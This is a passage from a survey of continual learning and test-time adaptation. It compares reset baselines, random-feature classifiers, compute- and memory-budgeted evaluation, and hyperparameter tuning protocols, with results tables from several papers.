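In test-time adaptation, a pretrained classifier keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it meets in use. A common method, Tent, changes a few of the network's weights so that its predictions become more confident. Because the model is learning from its own mistakes, over a long stream it may end up assigning almost every image to a handful of classes.

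In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) say that a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same network without adaptation. They suspected that the usual benchmark, CIN-C, was too short to show collapse. It runs through 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, with 50,000 images of each. Their benchmark, CCC, has 7.5 million images per run. One corruption fades out while the next fades in, and the mixture keeps the difficulty constant for a network that doesn't adapt.

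Their baseline, RDumb, adapts with an existing method called ETA, which learns only from confident and varied predictions. After every 1,000 batches of 64 images, it puts back the original weights. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
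| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA and ETA look like large improvements on CIN-C, but both collapse on the longer stream. CoTTA collapses even though it restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step to prevent this. Resetting the model works because it discards accumulated errors before they become serious. The model loses little useful adaptation because it adapts again quickly.

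EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights, was the only earlier method in this table that avoided collapse. Its gap to RDumb on CCC-Hard is within the variation between runs. But on CCC-Medium with a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5%, below the unadapted network at 42.0% and RDumb at 50.2%. RDumb beat EATA on seven of nine networks and was at most 0.4 points behind on the other two.

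RDumb has since become a standard comparison, and newer methods do beat it. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. They also reset only the layers nearest the output, and more of them the stronger the concentration. They added RDumb's fixed resets and their own adaptive ones to several existing methods (mean accuracy over the three CCC levels, in per cent):

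| Method | Alone | With fixed resets | With adaptive resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 20.86 | 32.89 | 36.73 |
| EATA | 29.84 | 33.66 | 35.80 |
| ROID | 34.28 | 35.05 | 38.81 |
| PeTTA | 21.84 | 21.67 | 23.38 |

Fixed resets still rescue ETA, and the scores closely match the original ones. They add less to ROID, which already blends the original weights back into the network, and nothing to PeTTA. They can also do harm when the data change at irregular times. In a single-seed test on a version of CCC-Hard where each corruption lasts for a random period, ROID scored 16.51% alone, 15.99% with fixed resets and 21.56% with adaptive ones.

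Most of the adaptive method's advantage comes from CCC-Hard, and Lim and colleagues chose the method's settings on a small part of a held-out CCC-Hard run. With a vision transformer, the method's lead over fixed resets shrank to one to two points. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also criticises RDumb because accuracy drops after every reset and someone has to choose the interval. The method it proposes avoids that choice but performs only about as well as RDumb.

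### Random features

The class-mean baseline depends on a good pretrained network. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, asked what happens if the features are random. Their method, RanDumb, multiplies the raw pixels by fixed random vectors ωᵢ and takes cosines and sines:

φ(x) = (1/√D) [cos(ω₁·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, cos(ω_D·x), sin(ω_D·x)]

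Images that are close in pixel space get similar features, and the similarity falls off smoothly with distance. RanDumb then assigns an image to the nearest class mean, using a distance that accounts for correlations between features. It processes each example once and stores none. φ is fixed, so the method learns no representation.

They took their rivals' scores from the tables of earlier papers. In the strictest setting, where the classes arrive one at a time in a single pass, the accuracies in per cent were:

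| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay (ER) | 500 | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| GDumb | 500 | 91.0 | 50.7 | 8.2 | not reported |
| EWC | 0 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PEC | 0 | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Training once on all classes, mixed | all | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

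RanDumb beats everything except PEC on CIFAR-10. PEC trains a small network for each class, so it also avoids most forgetting. RanDumb's lead on CIFAR-100 depends on a smoothing constant that differs between datasets. With the value that works best for miniImageNet, it would score about 26.1%, slightly below PEC.

The bottom row explains most of the result. A network trained in a single pass over all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, thoroughly mixed, reached 33.0%. Mixing the classes removes the cause of forgetting, so the low score comes from too little training. A method on this benchmark can therefore gain little from retaining old classes well, because no network learns them well to begin with. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too restrictive for research on learned representations.

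RanDumb loses its advantage as the memory grows. With 1,000 stored images, GDumb scored 61.2% on Split CIFAR-10 and RanDumb scored 55.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, GDumb led by one percentage point with 2,000 stored images.

They also replaced RanDumb's random features with those of a frozen pretrained transformer and compared this version on seven datasets with an improved RanPAC, which adapts the network on the first task and then freezes it. RanDumb won on three datasets, lost on three and tied on one. Most prompt methods did very badly in this test, but it gave them only two classes at the start and one in each later task, with settings meant for larger tasks. Their poor results may be due more to that mismatch than to a weakness of prompts in general.

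### When the stream does not wait

All these comparisons measure accuracy, and some of them let methods use very different amounts of computing. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) includes training time in the test. As in prequential evaluation, the model predicts each batch of images before training on it. If training takes too long, the next batch arrives anyway and the outdated model predicts it.

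Suppose a method takes four times as long to train on a batch as the stream takes to deliver one. It starts training on batch 1 and finishes just as batch 5 arrives. Meanwhile, the untrained model has to predict batches 2, 3 and 4, which the method never trains on. The model trained on batch 1 then predicts batches 5 to 8 while the method trains on batch 5. For these predictions, the newest batch the model has learned from is four to seven batches old, whereas a method that keeps up with the stream has always learned from the previous batch.

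They ran the test on the 39 million photographs of CLOC. The batches had 128 images, so a method that kept up would make about 300,000 updates, and one that was four times as slow would make about 75,000. The researchers assumed that ER exactly keeps up. They worked out the other methods' speeds from the number of arithmetic operations that each needs compared with ER, and gave each method a memory of 40,000 images:

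| Method | What it adds to ER | Cost relative to ER | Average online accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | | 1 | 20.27 |
| ACE | A different loss for new images | 1 | 19.42 |
| LwF | Outputs of an older copy of the network | 1.33 | 18.69 |
| RWalk | A penalty on changes to important weights | 2 | 16.07 |
| MIR | A search for the most endangered stored images | 2.5 | 11.89 |
| PoLRS | Three copies of the network, to choose a learning rate | 3 | 13.59 |
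| GSS | Extra passes to keep the memory diverse | 6 | 9.10 |

No method in the table is exactly four times as slow as the stream. PoLRS and GSS are the nearest on either side, so a method of that speed would probably score around 10% to 13% unless it learned much more from each batch. ER also came first with memories of 10,000 and 20,000 images.

A company could run a slow method on more computers, so Ghunaim and colleagues also tested each method on a stream slow enough for it to keep up. They let ER use the spare time for extra training steps, so that it had the same computing budget as the method it was compared with. RWalk beat ordinary ER, and would have looked like an improvement without this control, but it did not beat ER with the extra steps. That version of ER also beat GSS by 17 points and PoLRS by 9.5.

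The fast test may overstate the penalty for slowness. On CLOC, the blind classifier from Hammoud and colleagues scored about 17% from recent labels alone, more than RWalk, PoLRS, MIR or GSS. A slow method loses access to the newest labels, so part of its deficit may come from missing this shortcut rather than from learning less about the photographs. The slow-stream test is better evidence of how much methods learn about the photographs, because every method there trains on every batch.

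### A fixed budget per step

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, let every method store all past data but gave it a fixed number of training steps each time new data arrived. They argue for limiting computing because it costs far more than storage. Storing the whole CLEAR benchmark in the cloud costs at most 6 cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about 100 dollars. The computing limit also limits how much of the stored data a method can use, because it doesn't have enough training steps to go over all of it.

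Their larger streams begin with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet in memory and add another 1.2 million images of 1,000 new classes over 20 steps. At each step, a method may train on 400 batches of 1,500 images, equal to a quarter to a half of the images stored. The third stream is CGLM, which contains the landmark photographs in time order, with 100 batches per step.

The baseline draws a class-balanced random sample from everything stored and trains on it. The researchers compared it with the three main kinds of improvement in replay methods, and charged each for its extra work:

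- Cleverer choice of examples, such as picking a varied set by clustering, got half the training steps because it needs additional passes through the network. It did significantly worse than plain random sampling.
- Distillation, which keeps the new network's outputs close to those of an older copy, got two-thirds of the steps. The best version scored 54.9% on the stream with shuffled classes and the baseline 55.9%. On CGLM, the scores were 26.4% and 35.7%.
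- Corrections to the network's last layer cost almost nothing, so they got the full budget. Some helped in the early steps, but none was consistently better than the baseline.

On CGLM, the baseline's lead over distillation shrank from 11.4 points at a budget of 40 batches per step to 3.9 points at 400. Distillation may therefore catch up when computing is plentiful, as it usually is when researchers test it.

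How the experimenter counts compute also matters. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues counted distillation as using one and a half times as much compute as ordinary training. Ghunaim and colleagues put LwF, which also uses distillation, at one and a third times. With the lower figure, distillation would have had 300 batches per step instead of 267. The extra batches could hardly close a nine-point gap on CGLM, but they might matter for the one-point gap on the ImageNet stream.

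Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues also tried training only the last layer, which let them take three times as many steps. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, this finished 23.7 points behind training the whole network. With one also pretrained on a billion Instagram images, the gap was 9.5 points. Freezing the features to save computing therefore works better when the features are strong.

### What counts as memory

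Many comparisons give each method the same number of stored images but don't count the other memory it uses, which can be misleading. *Continual Learning with Support Boundary Experience Blending* (2025) reports that the methods FOSTER and CLIB scored 52.80% and 49.22% on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images each. But FOSTER also kept four frozen networks, so it used 634 megabytes, compared with 301 for CLIB.

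Methods that store no images can also need a lot of memory. RanDumb needs the covariance of its 25,000 features, a table of 625 million numbers. At four bytes each, these take 2.5 gigabytes, or half that if the program stores each symmetric pair once. The entire CIFAR-100 training set takes about 0.15 gigabytes. With 1,000 features, the table shrinks to about 4 megabytes, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls by 7 points to about 21.6%. That is above ER's 12.5% with 500 stored images but below PEC's 26.5%.

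Some recent work counts memory more carefully. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, counts the network and everything else a method stores, and compares methods at several total sizes. *CRAM* (2025), on learning from video, gives every method the same amount of memory, measured in megabytes. Its GDumb baseline fills that memory with raw frames, while the proposed method stores compressed frames that take up 256 times less space. Hsu and colleagues gained almost five points on Split MNIST from much milder compression, so a fair comparison would also need to let the baseline compress its images.

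*CLIMB* (2026) fixes both compute and memory, giving each method the same number of backward passes and 2,500 stored images. One competing method didn't fit these limits because its memory grew to between 6,000 and 15,000 image patches and it used far more compute. Its score is therefore included only as a rough reference.

The best method can depend on whether memory or computing is scarce. When memory is tiny and computing is unrestricted, as in many older benchmarks, training for a long time on a few well-chosen examples works well. When all the data fit on a cheap disk and computing is scarce, plain random replay is hard to beat. *MIITA* (2026) found the same dependence with small language models. The replay methods it tested performed much worse under tight storage budgets, but one of them was the best of all the methods when storage was practically unlimited.

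### Replies on behalf of the specialised methods

The most practical objection to GDumb and plain replay, however well they score, is that some organisations can't keep the data. A hospital may have to delete patient records, and a company may have to honour deletion requests. Class means and RanDumb can still be used because they keep only summary statistics, but they perform well only when fixed features suit the problem.

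Specialised methods can have an advantage when no data can be stored. PackNet, for example, reserves a separate subset of the network's weights for each task. In the GDumb experiments on Tiny ImageNet, where the model knew which task each image belonged to, PackNet scored 55.96% without storing any images. GDumb scored 57.27% with 9,000 stored images and 45.50% with 4,500. The networks differed, so the exact gaps mean little, but PackNet came close to GDumb's higher score without stored data, which makes it useful where storage is forbidden.

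Another reply is that a strong baseline may be evidence against the benchmark more than against the methods. Hsu and colleagues warn that their strong baselines don't mean a scenario is solved, because a harder dataset or a longer sequence of tasks can easily make the scenario difficult again. The RDumb results support this. CIN-C was too short to reveal a serious fault in CoTTA and ETA, and researchers later developed methods that beat periodic resets on a longer benchmark.

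This reply is convincing only if specialised methods do better on benchmarks with more room for improvement. The results for the pretrained version of RanDumb give some idea of whether they do, because Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues also trained a network on all the classes together, which indicates how much a continual-learning method could gain. On a dataset of bird species, RanDumb scored 88.5% and joint training 91.1%, so there was little to gain. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, RanDumb scored 64.9% and joint training 86.6%, and RanPAC reached 69.4%. On a dataset of car models, RanDumb scored 67.1% and joint training 86.9%, but RanPAC scored only 57.3%.

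## What happens when methods are tuned on one dataset and tested on another?

RanDumb's lead over PEC on CIFAR-100 depended on the value of its smoothing constant. Almost every continual-learning method has settings like this, and researchers usually choose them using results on the same benchmark they report. Nobody can tune settings this way on a real stream.

### The usual protocol

*Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) describes how researchers tune and evaluate a method on the same benchmark. They divide the benchmark into tasks, train through the whole sequence with many combinations of hyperparameters, and keep the combination that scores best. Then they train once more with those settings on the same sequence and report the result. Careful researchers choose the settings on validation images and compute the final score on separate test images. But Cha and Cho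 list many papers that chose settings on the test images, including those that introduced BiC, PODNet, DER and FOSTER.

Choosing settings by their scores on the test images raises the reported score even if the settings make no difference. If 30 combinations are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 30 will look about two points better than it is. Separate test images and a fresh training run remove this error, but the settings are still tuned to one dataset and one way of dividing it.

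A deployed learner sees its data stream only once. It has to fix its learning rate before the later tasks arrive, and it can't start again if that choice causes heavy forgetting. Tuning on the whole stream conflicts with these limits, most sharply in online continual learning. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021), a survey, points out that the online setting allows a single pass over the data, yet many researchers make repeated passes over the whole sequence to choose their hyperparameters.

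Researchers can also bias a comparison by tuning the new method and running its rivals at their published settings. Cha and Cho ran several class-incremental methods on 100 ImageNet classes in ten tasks, first with the published settings and then with settings from their own search on the same data. The search raised BiC's final accuracy from 39.6% to 54.2%. FOSTER scored 58.4% after the search, so tuning only FOSTER would have given it a lead of almost 19 points over BiC, compared with about 4 points when both were tuned.

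### Separate data for tuning and testing

Cha and Cho propose a protocol with two phases. In the first, they draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and train the method with each combination on five sequences with different class orders. They keep the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy. In the second phase, they train the method with those settings on five sequences from other data, with the same number of tasks and of classes per task. They judge the method only by its score in the second phase. The experiments took more than 8,000 training runs.

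An operator could do much the same before deployment by building a simulated stream from available data and tuning on it. The simulated stream may not resemble the real one, so Cha and Cho test both similar and dissimilar pairs. A similar pair is two parts of one dataset with no classes in common, such as two halves of CIFAR-100, while a dissimilar pair matches half of CIFAR-100 with 50 ImageNet classes.

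The 2021 survey had already used a protocol that divides a stream into one part for tuning and another for training and evaluation. According to Cha and Cho, earlier researchers applied such protocols only to a few older methods, which left the rankings of recent ones untested.

### Networks trained from scratch

The methods in Cha and Cho's first group start without pretraining and store 1,000 or 2,000 images from earlier tasks. They include DER, which adds a feature extractor for each task, and three later methods, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, whose papers report slightly better scores than DER's. WA is an older method, from 2020, that also uses stored images. The table shows final accuracy (%) on the test dataset for six of the ten comparisons. In the six-task streams, the first task contains half of the classes.

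| Tuning data → test data | Tasks | DER | FOSTER | BEEF | MEMO | WA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → other ImageNet classes (100 each) | 10 | 70.2 | 61.5 | failed | 61.9 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet → other ImageNet classes (100 each) | 6 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
| CIFAR → other CIFAR classes (50 each) | 10 | 63.5 | 60.0 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR → ImageNet (50 each) | 10 | 63.4 | 62.1 | failed | 54.9 | 53.6 |
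| ImageNet → other ImageNet classes (50 each) | 6 | 70.3 | 68.4 | failed | 50.9 | 55.7 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR (50 each) | 6 | 64.8 | 65.3 | failed | 50.6 | 56.1 |

DER had the highest final accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons. FOSTER beat it by half a point in the other, which is within the variation between class orders, but trailed it by about three points on average over all ten. BEEF produced scores in only three comparisons. In the others, its training loss became "not a number" for some random seeds, a numerical failure that ends learning. This also happened with its published settings on 100 ImageNet classes, so an unlucky search for settings doesn't explain the failures.

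Cha and Cho also conclude from the first comparison that FOSTER and MEMO fall well below older methods such as WA and BiC, but this depends on the metric. By average incremental accuracy, WA scored 72.9%, MEMO 71.4% and FOSTER 68.4%. By final accuracy, MEMO and FOSTER were slightly ahead of WA.

DER led, but its network grows with every task, and it ended with far more parameters than the competing methods. Its training time was moderate. BiC, BEEF and MEMO took about as long or longer and scored lower.

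### Did the settings fail to carry over?

The results suggest that FOSTER and MEMO failed on new data, but both were already behind DER on the tuning data. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, split into ten tasks, DER's final accuracy after the search was 63.3%, compared with 58.4% for FOSTER and 57.9% for MEMO. DER was also slightly ahead when all three used their published settings. Much of FOSTER's reported gain over DER disappeared when the same researchers ran both methods under the same conditions.

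Cha and Cho did not tune any method directly on the test data, which would have shown how much each one lost by carrying its settings over. Their similar pairs offer a substitute. Each 50-class test dataset appears twice, once with settings from the same source and once with settings from the other source. The table gives the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, when the settings come from the other source:

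| Method | Test on CIFAR, 10 tasks | Test on CIFAR, 6 tasks | Test on ImageNet, 10 tasks | Test on ImageNet, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | +0.1 | −3.2 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| FOSTER | −1.4 | −1.1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| PODNet | −3.0 | −1.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| WA | +2.8 | −5.2 | +1.8 | +5.8 |
| MEMO | −1.7 | −14.1 | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| BiC | −1.6 | −18.6 | −1.7 | +1.6 |

FOSTER lost almost nothing on average, less than DER did. Its settings carry over well between these datasets, but it is a weaker method than DER in this test. On the six-task CIFAR stream, MEMO lost 14 points and BiC lost 19 with settings from ImageNet, so their scores on a new dataset depend heavily on where the settings came from.

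Settings from the other source also improved the score in several cells, by as much as 5.8 points for WA. Similarity alone wouldn't explain this. The gains probably reflect chance in the search, since 30 random draws may include a good combination on one dataset and miss it on another.

### Pretrained networks

Cha and Cho ran a second group of six methods on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt learn prompts. Adam-Adapter (unrelated to the Adam optimiser), RanPAC and EASE classify images by comparing their features with class averages. EASE, the newest of these, trains a small extra module for each task. The datasets were bird photographs, ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong.

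With published settings on the bird dataset, RanPAC and EASE scored 78.3% and 77.1%. In the 20 comparisons on new data, RanPAC had the best final accuracy of all six methods in 15, while EASE did worse than the older and simpler Adam-Adapter in 15.

With EASE, unlike FOSTER, the tuning data made a large difference. The next table shows final accuracy (%) on the same ten tasks from ImageNet-R, with settings from two sources:

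| Method | Settings from other ImageNet-R classes | Settings from birds |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| DualPrompt | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| Adam-Adapter | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| RanPAC | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| EASE | 78.3 | 63.4 |

EASE ranked second when its settings were tuned on similar data and last when they were tuned on bird images. The change made little difference to the other five methods. Someone who could predict the kind of images to come would lose little by choosing EASE.

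RanPAC's final accuracy can depend heavily on class order, which can't be seen from its average scores. In the five comparisons where it lost to EASE, the standard deviation of its final accuracy across class orders was between 16 and 32 points, while in the other 15 it was never above 3. In one of those five, with settings tuned on ImageNet-R and tested on 20 tasks from ImageNet-A, its final accuracy averaged 38.5%, but its average incremental accuracy was 67.7% and varied little. The model must have worked well for most of the stream and then collapsed near the end in some orders. Someone deploying a model gets only one class order, so a method with a lower average and no collapses could be the better choice.

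Some of the published gains from prompt methods held on new data. The papers introducing these methods reported gains of 7 to 10 points over their predecessors on the bird dataset. On new data, CODA-Prompt beat the older DualPrompt in 15 of the 20 comparisons, but its median lead was only 1.2 points.

### Is a search of 30 settings fair?

The result of a random search depends on how rare a method's good settings are. If they fill a share p of the search space, the probability that n independent draws include at least one is

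1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Thirty random draws of settings will include a good one with probability 0.79 if good settings fill 5% of a method's search space, and 0.26 if they fill 1%. The method with fewer good settings would need about 153 draws, or about five times as much computing, to reach 0.79.

Tuning on one dataset and testing on another could hurt a method like FOSTER. Cha and Cho searched over eight hyperparameters for DER, with about 25,000 possible combinations of values, and thirteen for FOSTER, with about 50 million. The number of combinations is not decisive by itself, because good settings become rarer only with each added hyperparameter that matters for accuracy.

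The search may have missed good settings. It ranked settings by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, and on the tuning data FOSTER's published settings scored 65.0 by this measure, while the settings the search chose scored 64.5. MEMO's published settings were also half a point better. These differences are within the noise, but a thorough search should have improved on the published settings, as the search did for DER.

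The search probably wasted about 20 out of 30 draws for the pretrained methods RanPAC, EASE and Adam-Adapter. It paired learning rates between 0.01 and 0.05 with a random choice of plain gradient descent, Adam or AdamW. Rates that high suit plain gradient descent, which the published settings of RanPAC and EASE use, but they are usually far too high for Adam and AdamW. Almost all the settings that the search selected for these methods used plain gradient descent.

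Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what a user would know. Someone who has to search from scratch on new data needs a longer search when few of a method's settings work well, and a benchmark should reflect that. But the user of a published method can start from its published settings, which a random search ignores. A fairer test would add those settings as a 31st candidate in the first phase. It would also report the second-phase score for several search budgets, because a method that is behind after 30 draws may be ahead after 150.

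Neither change is likely to put FOSTER or MEMO above DER, because DER also led with published settings. EASE's scores are less certain to stay low. A better search on birds might have found settings that also work on ImageNet-R, or settings that suit birds even more narrowly.

The protocol requires a lot of compute, as Cha and Cho acknowledge. Each method needs 150 training runs per tuning dataset before evaluation begins. They also keep the number of tasks and the classes per task the same in both phases, which assumes that an operator can predict the structure of the stream. All their experiments are on class-incremental image classification with many passes over each task, and they leave online learning and other domains for later work.

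### Tuning on the first task

Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, came to a more reassuring result. They compared the usual search over the whole stream with four schemes that don't look ahead:

- First-task tuning tries every combination on the first task alone, then keeps the best one for the rest of the stream.
- Current-task tuning searches again on each new task.
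- Two further schemes also search on each task, but they check the settings on old tasks as well, using either stored validation images or images from the replay memory.

Lee and colleagues applied these schemes to five replay methods with a memory of 5,120 images. For ER, iCaRL and ER-ACE, they tuned only the learning rate, choosing from ten values. ESMER had 30 combinations of settings, and DER++, a version of dark experience replay that is unrelated to DER, had 90. The table shows final accuracy (%) in class-incremental learning with ten tasks. The default settings are a learning rate of 0.001, which is standard in a popular software package, and a strength of 1 for every penalty.

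| Method | CIFAR-100, whole stream | CIFAR-100, first task | CIFAR-100, default | Tiny ImageNet, whole stream | Tiny ImageNet, first task | Tiny ImageNet, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 51.0 | 49.6 | 35.4 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 16.3 |
| iCaRL | 54.3 | 52.6 | 11.5 | 37.1 | 36.4 | 5.3 |
| ER-ACE | 55.6 | 56.4 | 42.7 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| ESMER | 56.2 | 56.6 | 42.9 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 33.1 |
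| DER++ | 56.0 | 55.2 | 46.1 | 39.9 | 36.0 | 25.7 |

Averaged over all the datasets, first-task tuning scored less than one point below tuning on the whole stream. The result held on streams of 20 tasks with a varying number of classes per task, from two to nine, although Lee and colleagues had expected these streams to favour schemes that search again on each task. They recommend first-task tuning because it is realistic and takes little compute. With ten tasks and 90 hyperparameter combinations, it needs about 100 single-task training runs, compared with about 900 for the whole-stream search.

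Tuning still matters even though the scores were similar. The default settings did much worse, and only a few of DER++'s 90 combinations came close to its best score.

The ranking of the methods also mostly stayed the same. On four of the five class-incremental streams, the same method came first whether tuning used the whole stream or only the first task. On the fifth, the uneven version of Tiny ImageNet, DER++ led with whole-stream tuning and ESMER with first-task tuning, but DER++'s score varied widely between its three runs.

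DER++ lost the most on Tiny ImageNet, 3.9 points. Tuning on a first task gives little information about how strongly a method should protect old knowledge, because there is nothing old to forget yet, and DER++ has two hyperparameters that control this protection. But ER-ACE lost 2.0 points with only a learning rate to choose, so the lack of information about protection can't be the whole explanation.

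The scheme that checks settings on the replay memory was less reliable than the others. With it, ESMER scored almost ten points lower on CIFAR-10, and DER++ scored 25.8% on uneven Tiny ImageNet, compared with 46.4% with whole-stream tuning. The model has already trained on the images in memory, so they make poor validation data.

### How both results can hold

Lee and colleagues ask how much performance a method loses when its settings come from less data, while Cha and Cho ask which method performs best when none is tuned on the test data. A method can lose little performance under realistic tuning and still rank below an older one, as FOSTER did.

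First-task tuning uses data from the same dataset as the rest of the stream, so it resembles Cha and Cho's similar pairs more than their dissimilar ones, which contain the largest losses, such as EASE's 15 points. Lee and colleagues also tuned one to three hyperparameters per method, while Cha and Cho tuned at least seven. Lee and colleagues' grid included the values that earlier papers had used on these benchmarks, so part of their search had already happened on whole streams.

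Both studies find that many methods lose little performance when their settings are tuned on a different dataset. The usual protocol can't identify the methods that lose more, because it never tests settings on a dataset other than the one they were tuned on.

Other researchers found more benefit in retuning on every task. *AdaCL* (Yildirim) uses an automatic search to adjust the learning rate, regularisation strength and memory size for each new task, and reports better accuracy and less forgetting. Part of the gain may come from adjusting the memory size, which Lee and colleagues held fixed. *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios* (Semola, Hurtado and colleagues, 2024) also argues for continual tuning and calls a grid search on validation data from all tasks unrealistic. The two sides disagree about whether settings should change during the stream, but neither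 defends the whole-stream search as a model of real use.

### Tuning for a fraction of a lifetime

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers usually tune the agent in the same simulated world, and for the same length of time, as in the final test. In *Position*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) call this practice lifetime tuning and argue that it is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning, where an agent should keep adapting to unforeseen changes.

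*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, explains why hyperparameters matter so much. DQN, a standard agent that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, has more than 14 of them. Some combinations make it learn slowly and steadily, while others make it follow every change. Tuning them over the agent's whole lifetime amounts to choosing the best algorithm for that environment in advance. A designer deploying an agent to control a water treatment plant can test the agent for a while, but not for its whole working life.

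The proposed protocol lets the designer tune an agent on k per cent of its n-step lifetime. Every combination of settings runs for 0.01·k·n steps, then the best one starts again and runs for all n steps with its settings fixed.

Mesbahi and colleagues tried this with k = 1 in a game where DQN catches falling objects with a paddle. The agent observes a grid, and two entries of the grid swap places every 10,000 steps. The tuning phase covers the first 100,000 of the agent's 10 million steps, which include ten swaps. DQN did well at first and then collapsed. It also collapsed on a pole-balancing task that never changed. The researchers tried three rules for choosing the best settings, and none prevented the collapse.

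Other agents and worlds gave similar results. SAC, an agent for continuous movements, controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of its life and run for the second. When tuned on 1% of its life, all of it spent walking, it learned to walk faster than with the default settings but hardly learned to run. In a larger world where the rewards for certain items swapped every 150,000 steps, DQN tuned on 20% of its life again started better than an agent with default settings and finished worse.

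Tuning on a small part of an agent's lifetime favors settings that learn quickly. In the catching game, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. In the pole task, tuning on 1% selected an agent that took random actions 1% of the time, compared with 10% after tuning on the full lifetime. Performance improved as more of the lifetime was used for tuning.

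A 1% window is harsh, and it is unsurprising that settings chosen for a short race do badly in a long one. But some agents passed the test. Mesbahi and colleagues added various techniques that help a network stay able to learn, and several of these prevented most of the collapse. The techniques had different strengths in different worlds:

| Technique | Worked well | Worked badly |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network | Balancing the pole | Changing rewards |
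| A penalty for moving away from the initial weights | Changing rewards, catching objects | Walking, then running |
| CReLU, which keeps more of the network's units active | Walking, then running | Changing rewards, after a good start |

No technique won everywhere, so a paper with only one of these worlds would have recommended a different one from a paper with another.

The 2025 paper reports that with lifetime tuning, all the algorithms did equally well, so researchers could not tell which ones suited continual learning. When tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime, recent continual-learning algorithms beat the standard ones. Limited tuning lowered the rank of several recent image classifiers in Cha and Cho's experiments but raised the rank of recent reinforcement-learning algorithms here, so it doesn't always count against new methods.

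Tuning on the first task and tuning on 1% of a lifetime both use only the beginning of the stream, yet Lee and colleagues saw small losses with the first and Mesbahi and colleagues saw collapses with the second. The most likely reason is the difference in stream length. Lee's image streams had between five and 20 tasks, and each task required much the same kind of learning as the first. Mesbahi's agents trained for up to a hundred times longer than their tuning phase, and the failures appeared only after that phase ended. A learning rate that slowly damages a network looks fine on a first task, so anyone who tunes on the beginning of a stream should check how long the settings stay good, using a simulated stream at least as long as the real one.

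### Practice in 2026

Some benchmarks now reserve separate data for tuning. TSCIL, a benchmark for class-incremental learning on time series, sets aside a stream of three tasks for tuning on its datasets with many tasks, then trains and scores methods on the remaining classes. *Combining Statistical Features and Deep Encodings for Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Time Series Classification* (2026) criticises this because the final model never learns the classes in the tuning stream, so it covers only part of the domain.

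This complaint is fair for a deployed system but weak for a benchmark, whose purpose is to compare methods. An operator could tune on three tasks and then train on all the classes, including those three. The drawback for the benchmark is a shorter test stream.

The same paper avoids the problem by using one fixed setting on all its datasets, with no tuning phase. If the setting works on datasets that differ in size and complexity, that is good evidence that a user could adopt it without a search, which is the kind of evidence Cha and Cho's protocol is meant to provide. But this holds only if the researchers fixed the setting before they saw results on those datasets. Adjusting it until it worked on all of them would be tuning on the test data. Comparisons with other methods need the same care, because a method with one carefully chosen setting may be compared with methods whose settings came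 from a three-task search.

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that deployed reinforcement learning agents should never stop adapting. They note that most agents now stop learning once deployed, until their performance drops and someone retrains them. An operator who follows this advice has no later retraining in which to correct a bad learning rate, so the settings chosen before deployment matter more.

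## Do rankings hold across datasets, models and training regimes?

Tuning each method separately on every dataset removes one cause of unstable rankings, but two well-tuned methods can still swap places between datasets because each may suit different data. Showing that a method is better in general requires separating its average advantage from the part that depends on the dataset.

### Average advantage and interaction

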